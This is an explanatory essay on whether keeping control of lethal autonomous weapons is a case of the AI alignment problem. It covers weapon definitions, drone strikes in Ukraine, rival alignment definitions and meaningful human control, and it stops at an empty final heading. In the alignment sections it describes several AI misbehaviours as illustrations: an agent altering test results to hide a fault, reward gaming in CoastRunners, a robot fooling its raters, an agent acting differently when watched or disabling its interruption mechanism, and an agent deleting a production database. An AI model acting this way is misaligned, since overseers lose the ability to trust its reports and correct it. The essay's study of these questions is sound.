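# Is Keeping Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapons a Case of the AI Alignment Problem?

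## The weapons, the alignment problem and the claim that joins them

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It is called lethal when its targets include people. Such weapons range from guns that shoot down missiles to drones that search for targets. Government experts have been discussing them in Geneva since 2014. AI alignment is a separate field of research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, argued in 2020 that the two problems belong together.

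### What makes a weapon autonomous

The "select and engage" formula comes from the US government, which since 2012 has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can, after activation, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021. The British government set a much stricter standard, requiring an autonomous system to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without human oversight.

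In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, a submission to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark compares these definitions and points out that they differ greatly in scope. The American wording covers some weapons that already exist, while the British wording seems to cover only machines controlled by a far more sophisticated future AI. This is presumably how the Ministry of Defence could say that it neither operates nor plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks, held under a 1980 treaty on particular conventional weapons, have not resolved the matter, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, international forums have no agreed definition. Enemark complains that arguments over the word "autonomy" distract from the more useful question of which weapons states ought to permit.

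U.S. military rules for these weapons depend on the definition. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (in much of the international debate, the phrase is "meaningful human control" instead). A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else break off or request new input. With some exceptions, a new autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it goes into service.

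That rulebook is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Secretary of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, a period that ended on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask about any change that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or curtails human judgment. His letter, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), warns of friendly fire and civilian harm. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions and keeping the rest.

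Military writers describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is activated.

Official usage is looser than this. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters later reviewed. It describes in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. On that wording, someone who launches a drone and walks away might count as being in the loop, because he initiated an action. In response to the story,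 a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

A simple landmine has no human in any loop once a soldier has laid it, yet most people would hesitate to say that it selects a target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, describes harder cases in Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). A modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and some mines count vehicles so that the first explosion comes when the column is already inside the minefield. Sparrow says that such a mine, in a sense, chooses its target. The American directive excludes mines, so the question doesn't arise under it.

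A ship's anti-missile gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, finds incoming missiles by radar and can fire without an order while a crew member supervises, so the human is "on the loop". The gun fully meets the "select and engage" definition, yet almost nobody worries about it. The directive does not require senior review for supervised weapons of this sort when they defend crewed ships or bases against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number for people to handle.

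A loitering munition circles over an area until it detects something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, which both Enemark and Sparrow discuss, waits for an enemy radar to switch on and then crashes into it, without needing contact with an operator. The Harpy's makers have limited where and how long it can fly, but Enemark objects that it apparently cannot call off the attack if people walk up to the radar before it hits.

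The fourth weapon is a drone that continues to operate after jamming has cut its radio link. This description covers two kinds of drone. In the first, the pilot has already marked a tank or a person, and the software only keeps following it. In the second, the software searches for anything in a class of targets and attacks what it finds. Only the second kind selects a target in the sense of the definition, although the two may look the same from the ground.

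### Use in Ukraine

Much of the autonomy in the war in Ukraine consists of following a marked target. According to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, a Romanian version of New York Times reporting, the previous generation of AI-guided drones needed a pilot to confirm the target in real time and used the software only for the last few hundred metres, so that jamming could not divert them. The Russian V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025, carries a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin. A Ukrainian source in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes its machine vision as a self-guiding warhead, in other words a better homing device. By January 2026 both armies had drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack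 alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026).

The best-documented case of something more is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times reported on 24 August. Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station. It failed to clear a building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say that the drone was meant to choose its exact target itself, most probably propane tanks, once it came near the station.

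The physical evidence listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) consists of drones with cameras but no antennas, the Jetson Orin computers inside them, terrain images stored on an unencrypted module, and program code showing which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. Air-defence officials add that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted radio signals. The reporters saw and photographed wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the computers in the pictures. The wreckage of the drone that killed does not appear in the article, so for that drone the public has only the word of Ukrainian officials and forensic specialists, who may well be right but belong to one side of the war.

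The claim that the drone was choosing its own targets is an inference, and some items on the list support it better than others. The missing antenna is weak evidence, since a drone without one could be flying a preset route with the kind of algorithm autopilots have used for decades. The Times, as reported in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, replies that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. But the chip also held the terrain images that kept the drone on course, so navigation alone could explain why it was there. The main evidence is the code with its list of target types, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Nobody saw the drone reach a target it had chosen, because it hit a wall first.

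Sparrow accepts the reported facts but doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. People chose the petrol station and chose propane tanks as the type of target, so the software had little left to decide. He thinks the Harpy had comparable abilities long ago. To him, the new features were that civilians died, that Russia was the user, and that almost anybody can buy the chip. He and the Ukrainian investigators disagree about how much choosing it takes to "select" a target, and more evidence from the wreckage would not settle that. Under the "select and engage" definition, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon if it picked one tank among several without a person deciding which. If its targets were only objects, it would not count as a *lethal* autonomous weapon, even though three people died.

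Press claims that the strike was a first also need care, because they cover only Russian weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports what experts believe are the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, but gives no details that would help readers judge the claim. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026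 and killed no civilians. His statement is firmer evidence that testing took place than anything about the Russian drones, because it comes from the side that ran the tests.

### Machine learning and the alignment problem

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples or a score, and the computer works out its own rules from them in a process called training. To train a program that recognises trucks, engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures. The program guesses the label for each picture, and after every wrong guess an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program to make its next guess closer. The result is a classifier, a program that takes an image and outputs a label such as "river", "military truck" or "person", usually with a degree of confidence.

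A classifier responds to whatever patterns distinguished the pictures it was trained on, which may not be the features a person would name. The defenders of Zaporizhzhia have exploited this by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, so that the tanks no longer look like the ones in the training pictures.

Some systems learn from a reward instead of labels. The engineers write a formula that gives points for good results, let the system try many actions, and adjust it towards those that scored more. Some systems, such as chess programs, have a planner, which compares possible sequences of actions and takes the one it predicts will best achieve a goal. Nobody has reported a planner in the Molniya, which seems to have had a route, a classifier and instructions to fly at what the classifier found. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at Kharkiv's aviation institute, described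 it to the Times as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. It is hard because people can convey their intentions only through stand-ins such as rules, rewards and examples, and a system may satisfy the stand-in while missing the intention. (Researchers disagree over whether plain errors count, a question for the next section.)

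### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that keeping control of an autonomous weapon is an instance of the alignment problem, because the weapon is an AI system and control fails when its behaviour departs from what its operators intend. A more cautious version is that the two problems are analogous, so findings about one may help with the other even though each has parts that the other lacks. The weakest version, which involves no technical link, is that states that learn to regulate weapons will have had practice for regulating more powerful AI.

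The Future of Life Institute made all three claims in one argument in 2020, without distinguishing them. It called autonomous weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. It also said they showed "a surprising number of parallels" with the safety problems of such AI and were "a special case of a more general problem in AI safety and ethics".

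The Institute used "the general problem" to mean that making a system effective may be much easier than making it moral or lawful. Building a weapon that kills enemies is far easier than building one that kills only those whom the law of war permits it to kill. The Institute suspected that this gap might be wider for weapons than for any other use of AI, and that closing it might require AGI. This claim is about the difficulty of meeting one standard of conduct, and someone could accept it without believing that every failure of weapon control is a failure of alignment.

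Unpredictability comes up most often among the other technical parallels on the Institute's list. A weapon may meet situations unlike anything in its training. When many weapons from opposing sides react to one another, the outcome is even harder to predict, and events may move too fast for anyone to intervene. The Institute thought this corresponded closely to what the AI literature calls the "control problem", which is how to keep people able to direct, correct and stop a highly capable system. It added that combat creates a difficulty of its own, because a commander wants to be able to predict what his weapon will do, but an enemy will exploit any predictable behaviour.

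A weapon that can refuse illegal orders might also refuse legal ones, but a weapon that obeys every order removes a barrier to atrocity that human soldiers sometimes provide. In both fields it is unclear who is responsible, since nobody can sensibly blame the machine. The Institute also expected early systems to be dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. It traced all these problems to the mistaken assumption that AI will by default do what its makers want, as most engineered products do.

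Enemark, by contrast, treats AI, for the purpose of regulating weapons, as a technology that replaces human control of one specific function. He sets general AI aside as "highly speculative and thus less relevant". If he is right, the weapons problem is mostly about how to divide tasks between people and limited machines, and the control problem has little bearing on it. Events have made it harder to keep the two kinds of AI separate. In 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to supply commanders with targeting information, though he said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

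The choice of definition also affects the argument. Under the British definition, an autonomous weapon has to interpret its commander's intent, so building one raises a question of alignment. The American definition includes a munition that homes in on any radar signal, and it is not obvious what in such a device could misunderstand anyone. Similarly, Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about a mine that counts tanks, and easier to see that something is wrong when the system choosing targets resembles Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model.

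## What counts as an alignment problem

A mine that counts tanks could miscount them. Whether that would be a failure of alignment depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

### Rival definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI that far surpasses people. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses Bostrom's wording to define it as the problem of "how to control what the superintelligence would do". There are two kinds of proposed remedy. Capability control limits what the AI can do, for example by confining it to a closed computer environment or fitting an off switch. Motivational control shapes what the AI is disposed to do, so that it would cause no harm even without barriers. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control can only be a temporary safeguard against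 a superintelligence.

Bostrom's definition of the control problem covers only superintelligence, so no existing weapon raises it. Yampolskiy allows for a version of the problem for narrow AI (AI built for one kind of task), but his example of an easy case is a tic-tac-toe program, which an engineer can verify by checking its source code.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who speaks of value alignment, worries about a machine that achieves exactly the objective its makers gave it when that objective leaves out something they care about. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage in which Russell doubts that "mere humans" can rule out in advance every disastrous way of achieving a stated objective. According to *The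 Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he would rather align machines with people's preferences, perhaps through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses a narrower definition. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what you want it to do. A travel program that books a window seat because it wrongly believes its user likes window seats is still aligned in this sense, because the definition doesn't require success. But "trying" is hard to apply to simple machines, such as the munition that homes in on any radar signal.

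A formal definition by Worley, which Yampolskiy also quotes, avoids the word by comparing rankings. Let $h$ measure how much a person values an outcome and $s$ how much the system values it. The two are aligned over a given set of outcomes if every pair $p$ and $q$ from that set satisfies

$$h(q) \ge h(p) \implies s(q) \ge s(p).$$

In words, whenever the person likes $q$ at least as much as $p$, the system ranks $q$ at least as high as $p$. The formula doesn't require the system to know which action leads to $q$, so a system with a perfect ranking could still do a lot of damage by choosing the wrong actions. Oddly for a definition of alignment, a system that is indifferent to everything also satisfies the formula, because it gives $p$ and $q$ equal value.

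These writers disagree partly about what alignment is and partly about what a system should be aligned *with*. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things it could be aligned with. Consider a smoker who asks a household AI to order cigarettes. An AI aligned with his instructions orders any brand in any quantity, since he specified neither. An AI aligned with his intentions orders a pack of his usual brand. An AI aligned with his revealed preferences, meaning the wants that his past behaviour shows, might order a whole carton before he asks. An AI aligned with his informed preferences, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, might order nicotine patches instead. An AI aligned with his interests might refuse, whatever he wants. An AI aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines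 that, which could mean respecting his choice but also considering the harm his smoke could do to his children.

Gabriel finds a problem with every candidate. An AI may follow instructions too literally. For example, one trained to score highly in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. People's intentions can be mistaken or malicious, and an AI that acts faster than people can direct it will sometimes have to decide without any intentions to follow. People seldom face emergencies, so their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they would prefer in one. Even a rational, well-informed person may want to hurt somebody, and theft may be in that person's interest. Gabriel favours values, which raises the question of who gets to choose them. Researchers have not settled on his terms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*,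 a 2025 review, found that the literature uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

The choice matters immediately for weapons. A drone that kills prisoners on a commander's order is aligned with his intention but violates the law of war and most people's values.

### Alignment and control

Alignment concerns what a system is disposed to do, and control concerns whether people can direct or stop it. Bostrom's phrase covered both. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate them in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, their paper for Google DeepMind. They want to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, they also want system-level protections, often called "AI control", that monitor and restrict the model as if it were an untrusted insider.

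Either can exist without the other. Take a program that pays a company's bills:

| | Staff can stop a payment | Staff cannot stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| The program aims to pay what the company owes | Aligned and controlled: it pays the right bills, and staff can step in | Aligned but not controlled: it pays the right bills, but nobody could step in if it began to err |
| The program aims only to empty its queue of invoices | Misaligned but controlled: it tries to pay false invoices, and staff catch them | Neither: it pays false invoices, and the money is gone |

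A Harpy that hits the radar its operators intended, but has no link they could use to recall it, is like the program that pays the right bills unsupervised. Someone who thinks people must be able to intervene in every use of force will still object to it. Conversely, a weapon with a badly chosen goal might do no harm for years because an attentive operator vetoes its mistakes. So demanding human control is not the same as demanding alignment, although people want control largely because they can't be sure of alignment.

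### The broad and the strict sense

In the broad sense, an AI system is aligned when it does what people want, and any failure to do so is misalignment, whatever the cause. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) calls this sense "Task Reliability" and points out that aligning a system then just means making it better at its tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also defines alignment broadly, but adds that the system must keep doing what people want as it becomes more capable.

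In the strict sense, a system is aligned when it pursues the goals people intend, even if it makes errors in pursuing them. Christiano defines alignment this way. Leech and colleagues also follow the strict sense in dividing their subject, putting harm from incompetent systems under one heading and the aims of competent systems under another.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, but its broken sensor reads 15 when the room is at 22, so the heating runs all night. The thermostat is misaligned in the broad sense, because it is not doing what its owner wants, but not in the strict sense, because its goal (if a thermostat has one at all) was right and only the measurement was wrong. On the broad definition, every faulty appliance with a chip in it has an alignment problem, so the claim that autonomous weapons have one is true but hardly worth making.

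A video site's recommender, trained to show people whatever they are most likely to click on, can go wrong even when every part works. Clicks are a poor proxy for what viewers want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that the preferences people reveal by choosing can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to what they are used to. Judged by what viewers would want on reflection, the recommender has the wrong goal and is misaligned in both senses. Making it better at predicting clicks would not help, because it would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. But if the site's owners wanted only clicks, the recommender is aligned with the owners, and the conflict is between the owners and the viewers.

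An agent that writes software under a human overseer might break a feature, notice the fault and alter the test results so that the overseer won't find out. This is misalignment in both senses, and it is harder to deal with than the recommender because the overseer can no longer rely on the tests to find faults. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI confidently gives answers it knows are wrong and human scrutiny doesn't expose them.

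But a system can hide an error without planning to deceive anyone. Leech and colleagues describe a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts from a fixed viewpoint and rewarded whatever looked like a grasp, so the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which was easier than grasping it.

Whether the drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia had an alignment problem depends on which sense of the term is used. In the broad sense it did, because it did not do what its operators wanted. In the strict sense, failing to clear a building looks more like the problem with the thermostat. If the drone had a misaligned goal, it would more likely be in what its training had taught it to treat as a target.

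### Specification, robustness and assurance

Engineers often classify failures by the part of the work where they arise. *Safe Machine Learning*, the outline of an ICLR workshop, uses a three-part division that Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2018. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation. The recommender is badly specified, and the thermostat lacks robustness. With the agent that falsifies its test results, assurance has failed as well.

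*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) precisely distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. In its puzzles, an agent moves one square at a time on a small grid and collects a reward, R. A second score, R*, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers actually want. Any difficulty is one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are identical.

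In one puzzle the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for each step. A box stands in the way. The short route pushes the box to a place from which the agent can't move it back, and a longer route avoids this. R takes no notice of the box, but R* deducts five points if it ends up stuck against a wall and ten if it is in a corner. An agent that is good at earning R therefore takes the short route. In another puzzle, the agent pays a penalty for crossing a certain square only when a supervisor is present, and it has information about whether one is. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. (The comparison is imperfect, because the carmakers wanted the cars to do that.)

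In the specification puzzles, two standard learning programs, once tuned, collected R quite well but did poorly on R*, the score that counted. Leike and colleagues accept that this may seem unfair, since the programs had no access to R*, but they expect the same situation to arise in real safety-critical systems. A designer who forgets about the vase in the robot's path also gives the robot an R that differs from his R*.

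In trained systems, alignment problems can be hard to separate from robustness problems. Even if the stated reward is correct, the system may learn a different goal that happened to fit the training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Leech and colleagues note that one can therefore view alignment as a kind of robustness problem, in which the system has to carry the intended goal over to new situations.

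*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes failures of this sort in machines far short of general intelligence. It calls them accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot's objective covers only cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. It cannot ask people about every object it finds, so it may throw out someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers. While learning, it may try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may also be dangerous if its owners move it to a factory.

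The vase and disabled-vision examples involve a wrong objective, which the strict sense covers. The designers of the factory robot may have stated the right objective but given the robot too little relevant experience to pursue it safely, so only the broad sense applies. Amodei and colleagues studied both kinds of problem together. They thought talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this and tended to produce imprecise speculation.

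Enemark sets general AI aside when discussing weapons. Even if he is right about general AI, a narrow machine can have a wrong goal. But existing weapons may not have the alignment problem in a serious form. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be much more likely in complex environments, and thought an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way. A munition with one sensor and one kind of target may be too simple to do that.

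### Where recent work draws the line

Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that harm would follow, they call it a mistake. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They leave mistakes out of their plan because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering can greatly reduce them. They also distinguish misalignment from misuse by a user and from harm that arises when many people or systems interact and no single one is at fault.

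But they use "knowingly" very broadly. It covers a model with a bias that training has made instinctive, and a model that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. It is unclear whether a classifier that has learned to treat every van as a military vehicle has an instinctive bias or is simply mistaken, and the answer would determine whether the weapon that carries it is misaligned.

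*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) looks at the objective instead. An agent assigned to fix a storage overflow deletes a company's production database. If it was still trying to free up space, its objective was intact, but it took an action that the objective did not authorise. If it had abandoned the storage problem and adopted destruction as its aim, its objective had shifted. The command is the same in both cases, so an investigator cannot tell from the command alone which occurred. The paper treats both as violations of alignment, the first of the action and the second of the task, whereas the strict sense would include only the second.

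*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a version of the distinction that researchers can measure without deciding what a machine knows or wants. It divides a system's errors into bias, the part that is consistent, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper identifies failures dominated by bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and predicts that failures dominated by variance will resemble industrial accidents. But consistent error is only evidence of a wrong goal, not proof. A thermostat whose sensor always reads seven degrees low is also consistently wrong, even though its target temperature is correct.

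The amount of harm a system causes does not prove that it is misaligned either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. It argues for judging a system against intentions or other targets that people set beforehand. It also cites recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not harm results. By this reasoning, we cannot conclude from the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia that the drone was misaligned with the people who launched it unless we know what they wanted it to do.

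### Six questions for judging an instance

Either definition would settle the question almost automatically, since the broad one includes weapon control and Bostrom's excludes it. A more informative question is whether controlling a weapon has the features that make alignment difficult. A problem can lack some of these features and still be an alignment problem in the strict sense, but a problem with none of them, like the thermostat's, needs only a repair.

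1. Is the goal hard to state? The thermostat's owner can express his whole wish as one number. Nobody can list every object that a cleaning robot should leave alone.
2. Can the learned goal differ from the stated one? In a program that engineers wrote by hand, they can read the rule it follows. A trained system may have picked up a rule that nobody wrote.
3. Can the system gain by resisting correction? In one of the puzzles by Leike and colleagues, the agent earns more if it first disables the mechanism that interrupts it. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, is the absence of such resistance.
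4. Can people judge its decisions? The people who trained the robot to grasp a ball could not, because they saw it from only one side.
5. Whose intent counts? The recommender is aligned or misaligned depending on whether one asks the site's owners or its viewers.
6. Does the difficulty grow with capability? A better sensor cures the thermostat, but a better predictor of clicks makes the recommender worse.

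## What human control of a weapon requires

Negotiators on autonomous weapons rarely mention alignment. Their standard is "meaningful human control", which can be used to test the strongest version of the claim that controlling these weapons is a case of the alignment problem. If that version is true, a weapon should meet the standard if and only if it is aligned.

### Where the phrase came from

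The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons and is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new ones. In 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

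The word "meaningful" excludes token control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop but does nothing that an electrical relay could not do.

Diplomats took up the idea quickly. Christof Heyns, who had urged the United Nations to seek a moratorium on such weapons, told the Arms Control Association that there had been a lot of interest in human control over each attack at the Geneva meeting of May 2014. An American official thought it was too early to say where the talks were heading. The phrase probably succeeded partly because it was vague. Article 36 (2016) describes it as a way to structure the debate rather than as a conclusion.

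In the same year, the political researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to say what "meaningful human control" required in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The work was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which later called autonomous weapons a special case of AI safety. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding why, is not control in any substantial sense.

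Roff and Moyes derive four conditions from these premises. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the desired outcome, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. A person must start the attack while that information is still current, and timely intervention must remain possible. And somebody must be accountable. For very fast systems, Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another machine, perhaps within picoseconds, and it is hard to see how that part of the control is human.

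They apply these conditions to each attack separately. A general's approval of a whole campaign doesn't satisfy them, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a person's order. But they admit that the law doesn't specify how large an attack can be. One attack may hit several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart those objects can be or how long the attack can last.

Roff and Moyes also write that if the user's goal changes, human control requires "that the system be aligned with that new goal", and that the user must be able to check that this has happened. So for them, alignment is only part of control. Control also depends on what the user knows and who will answer for the result, which are facts about people.

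The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can finish judging before the weapon leaves the ground, whereas "control" suggests that he can still affect what it does. "Appropriate" also lets the required level vary from one weapon to another. The American directive also sets design requirements, which Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes. Trained operators must readily understand the weapon, and it must report its status and have clear procedures for switching it on and off. According to Wood, the Geneva group's 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". He suspects that some states found the older phrase too political, but he thinks the idea has survived.

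### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take their account of control from the philosophy of free will. They start with Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for what they do. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see that somebody in the street needs help, agree that he ought to go, and still be unable to leave the house, because his decision process doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

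Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for human control from the theory, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with Robert Nozick's idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A weapon tracks whether children are near a target if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. One correct report is weak evidence that it does this. They mention a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

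A weapon must also track reasons. If its users no longer had reason to attack, because the supposed fighters turned out to be children, its behaviour would have to change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfect tracking, and they say that how reliable it must be depends on the purpose. The reasons don't have to be the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the reasons behind the traffic laws even when its passenger is in a hurry. Engineers can improve tracking by improving the machine or by simplifying its surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

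Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold him responsible for those effects. The idea is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who can't control his car when it crashes, but whose responsibility we trace to his earlier choice to drink.

Without such a person there may be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise without bad intentions. The programmers know a weapon's limits exactly but assume its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept this but, for lack of training, think the weapon can do more than it can. As a result, no one is in a position to act on what the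 two groups know between them.

Meeting the tracing condition would be hard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could take over its software. They doubt that commanders can do this at present, so they disagree with those who think that NATO's existing targeting procedures guarantee control. But they reject the opposite view, that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

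### How much of this is alignment

Tracking is close to alignment in the broad sense, because a bad sensor undermines it as much as a wrong goal does. Christiano's travel program, which has mistaken information about window seats, is aligned in the strict sense but fails to track, because its choice doesn't vary with the user's actual preference.

Tracking differs from broad alignment in one way. A weapon that hits the right targets by luck has done what its users wanted, but it doesn't track the relevant reasons, because it would have hit the wrong targets in slightly different circumstances. Anyone who worries about goal misgeneralisation wants this kind of robustness too, so tracking is perhaps best understood as broad alignment that would hold if circumstances changed. It also raises Gabriel's question about what to align a system with, because somebody has to decide whose reasons are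 "relevant".

Tracing depends partly on what the weapon's user understands. Two armies could have identical weapons with the same software, which would behave the same way in every situation. One army gives its weapon to an officer who has trained with it for a year and knows that she will answer for its use. The other gives its weapon to an officer who has seen only the manufacturer's brochure. The first weapon satisfies tracing and the second may not, but no definition of alignment that looks only at the system and at what people want can distinguish them. Worley's formula, for example, contains nothing that depends on whether the person understands the machine.

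The nearest equivalent to tracing in AI safety is assurance, which covers the knowledge that tracing requires. But tracing also requires someone to accept responsibility for what the system does, and an engineering team could monitor a system very thoroughly without any member doing so.

Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague visits whose illness makes a cool room dangerous. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't respond to that reason and Wood forgets to act on it. He says he has been careless but has not lost control of the thermostat. He would also control a smarter thermostat that learned to sense how warm he felt, even while it cooled the room because he was wearing a thick sweater. Likewise, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun,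 though he uses it criminally. Wood adds that international law has never required weapons to respond to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer. They apply tracking to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so a person who resets the thermostat can supply the responsiveness the thermostat lacks. This answer works less well for a weapon that nobody can reset. If Wood is right about such weapons, controlling them requires only a competent person who knows what they will and won't do, and not much alignment.

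### Three jobs and five levels

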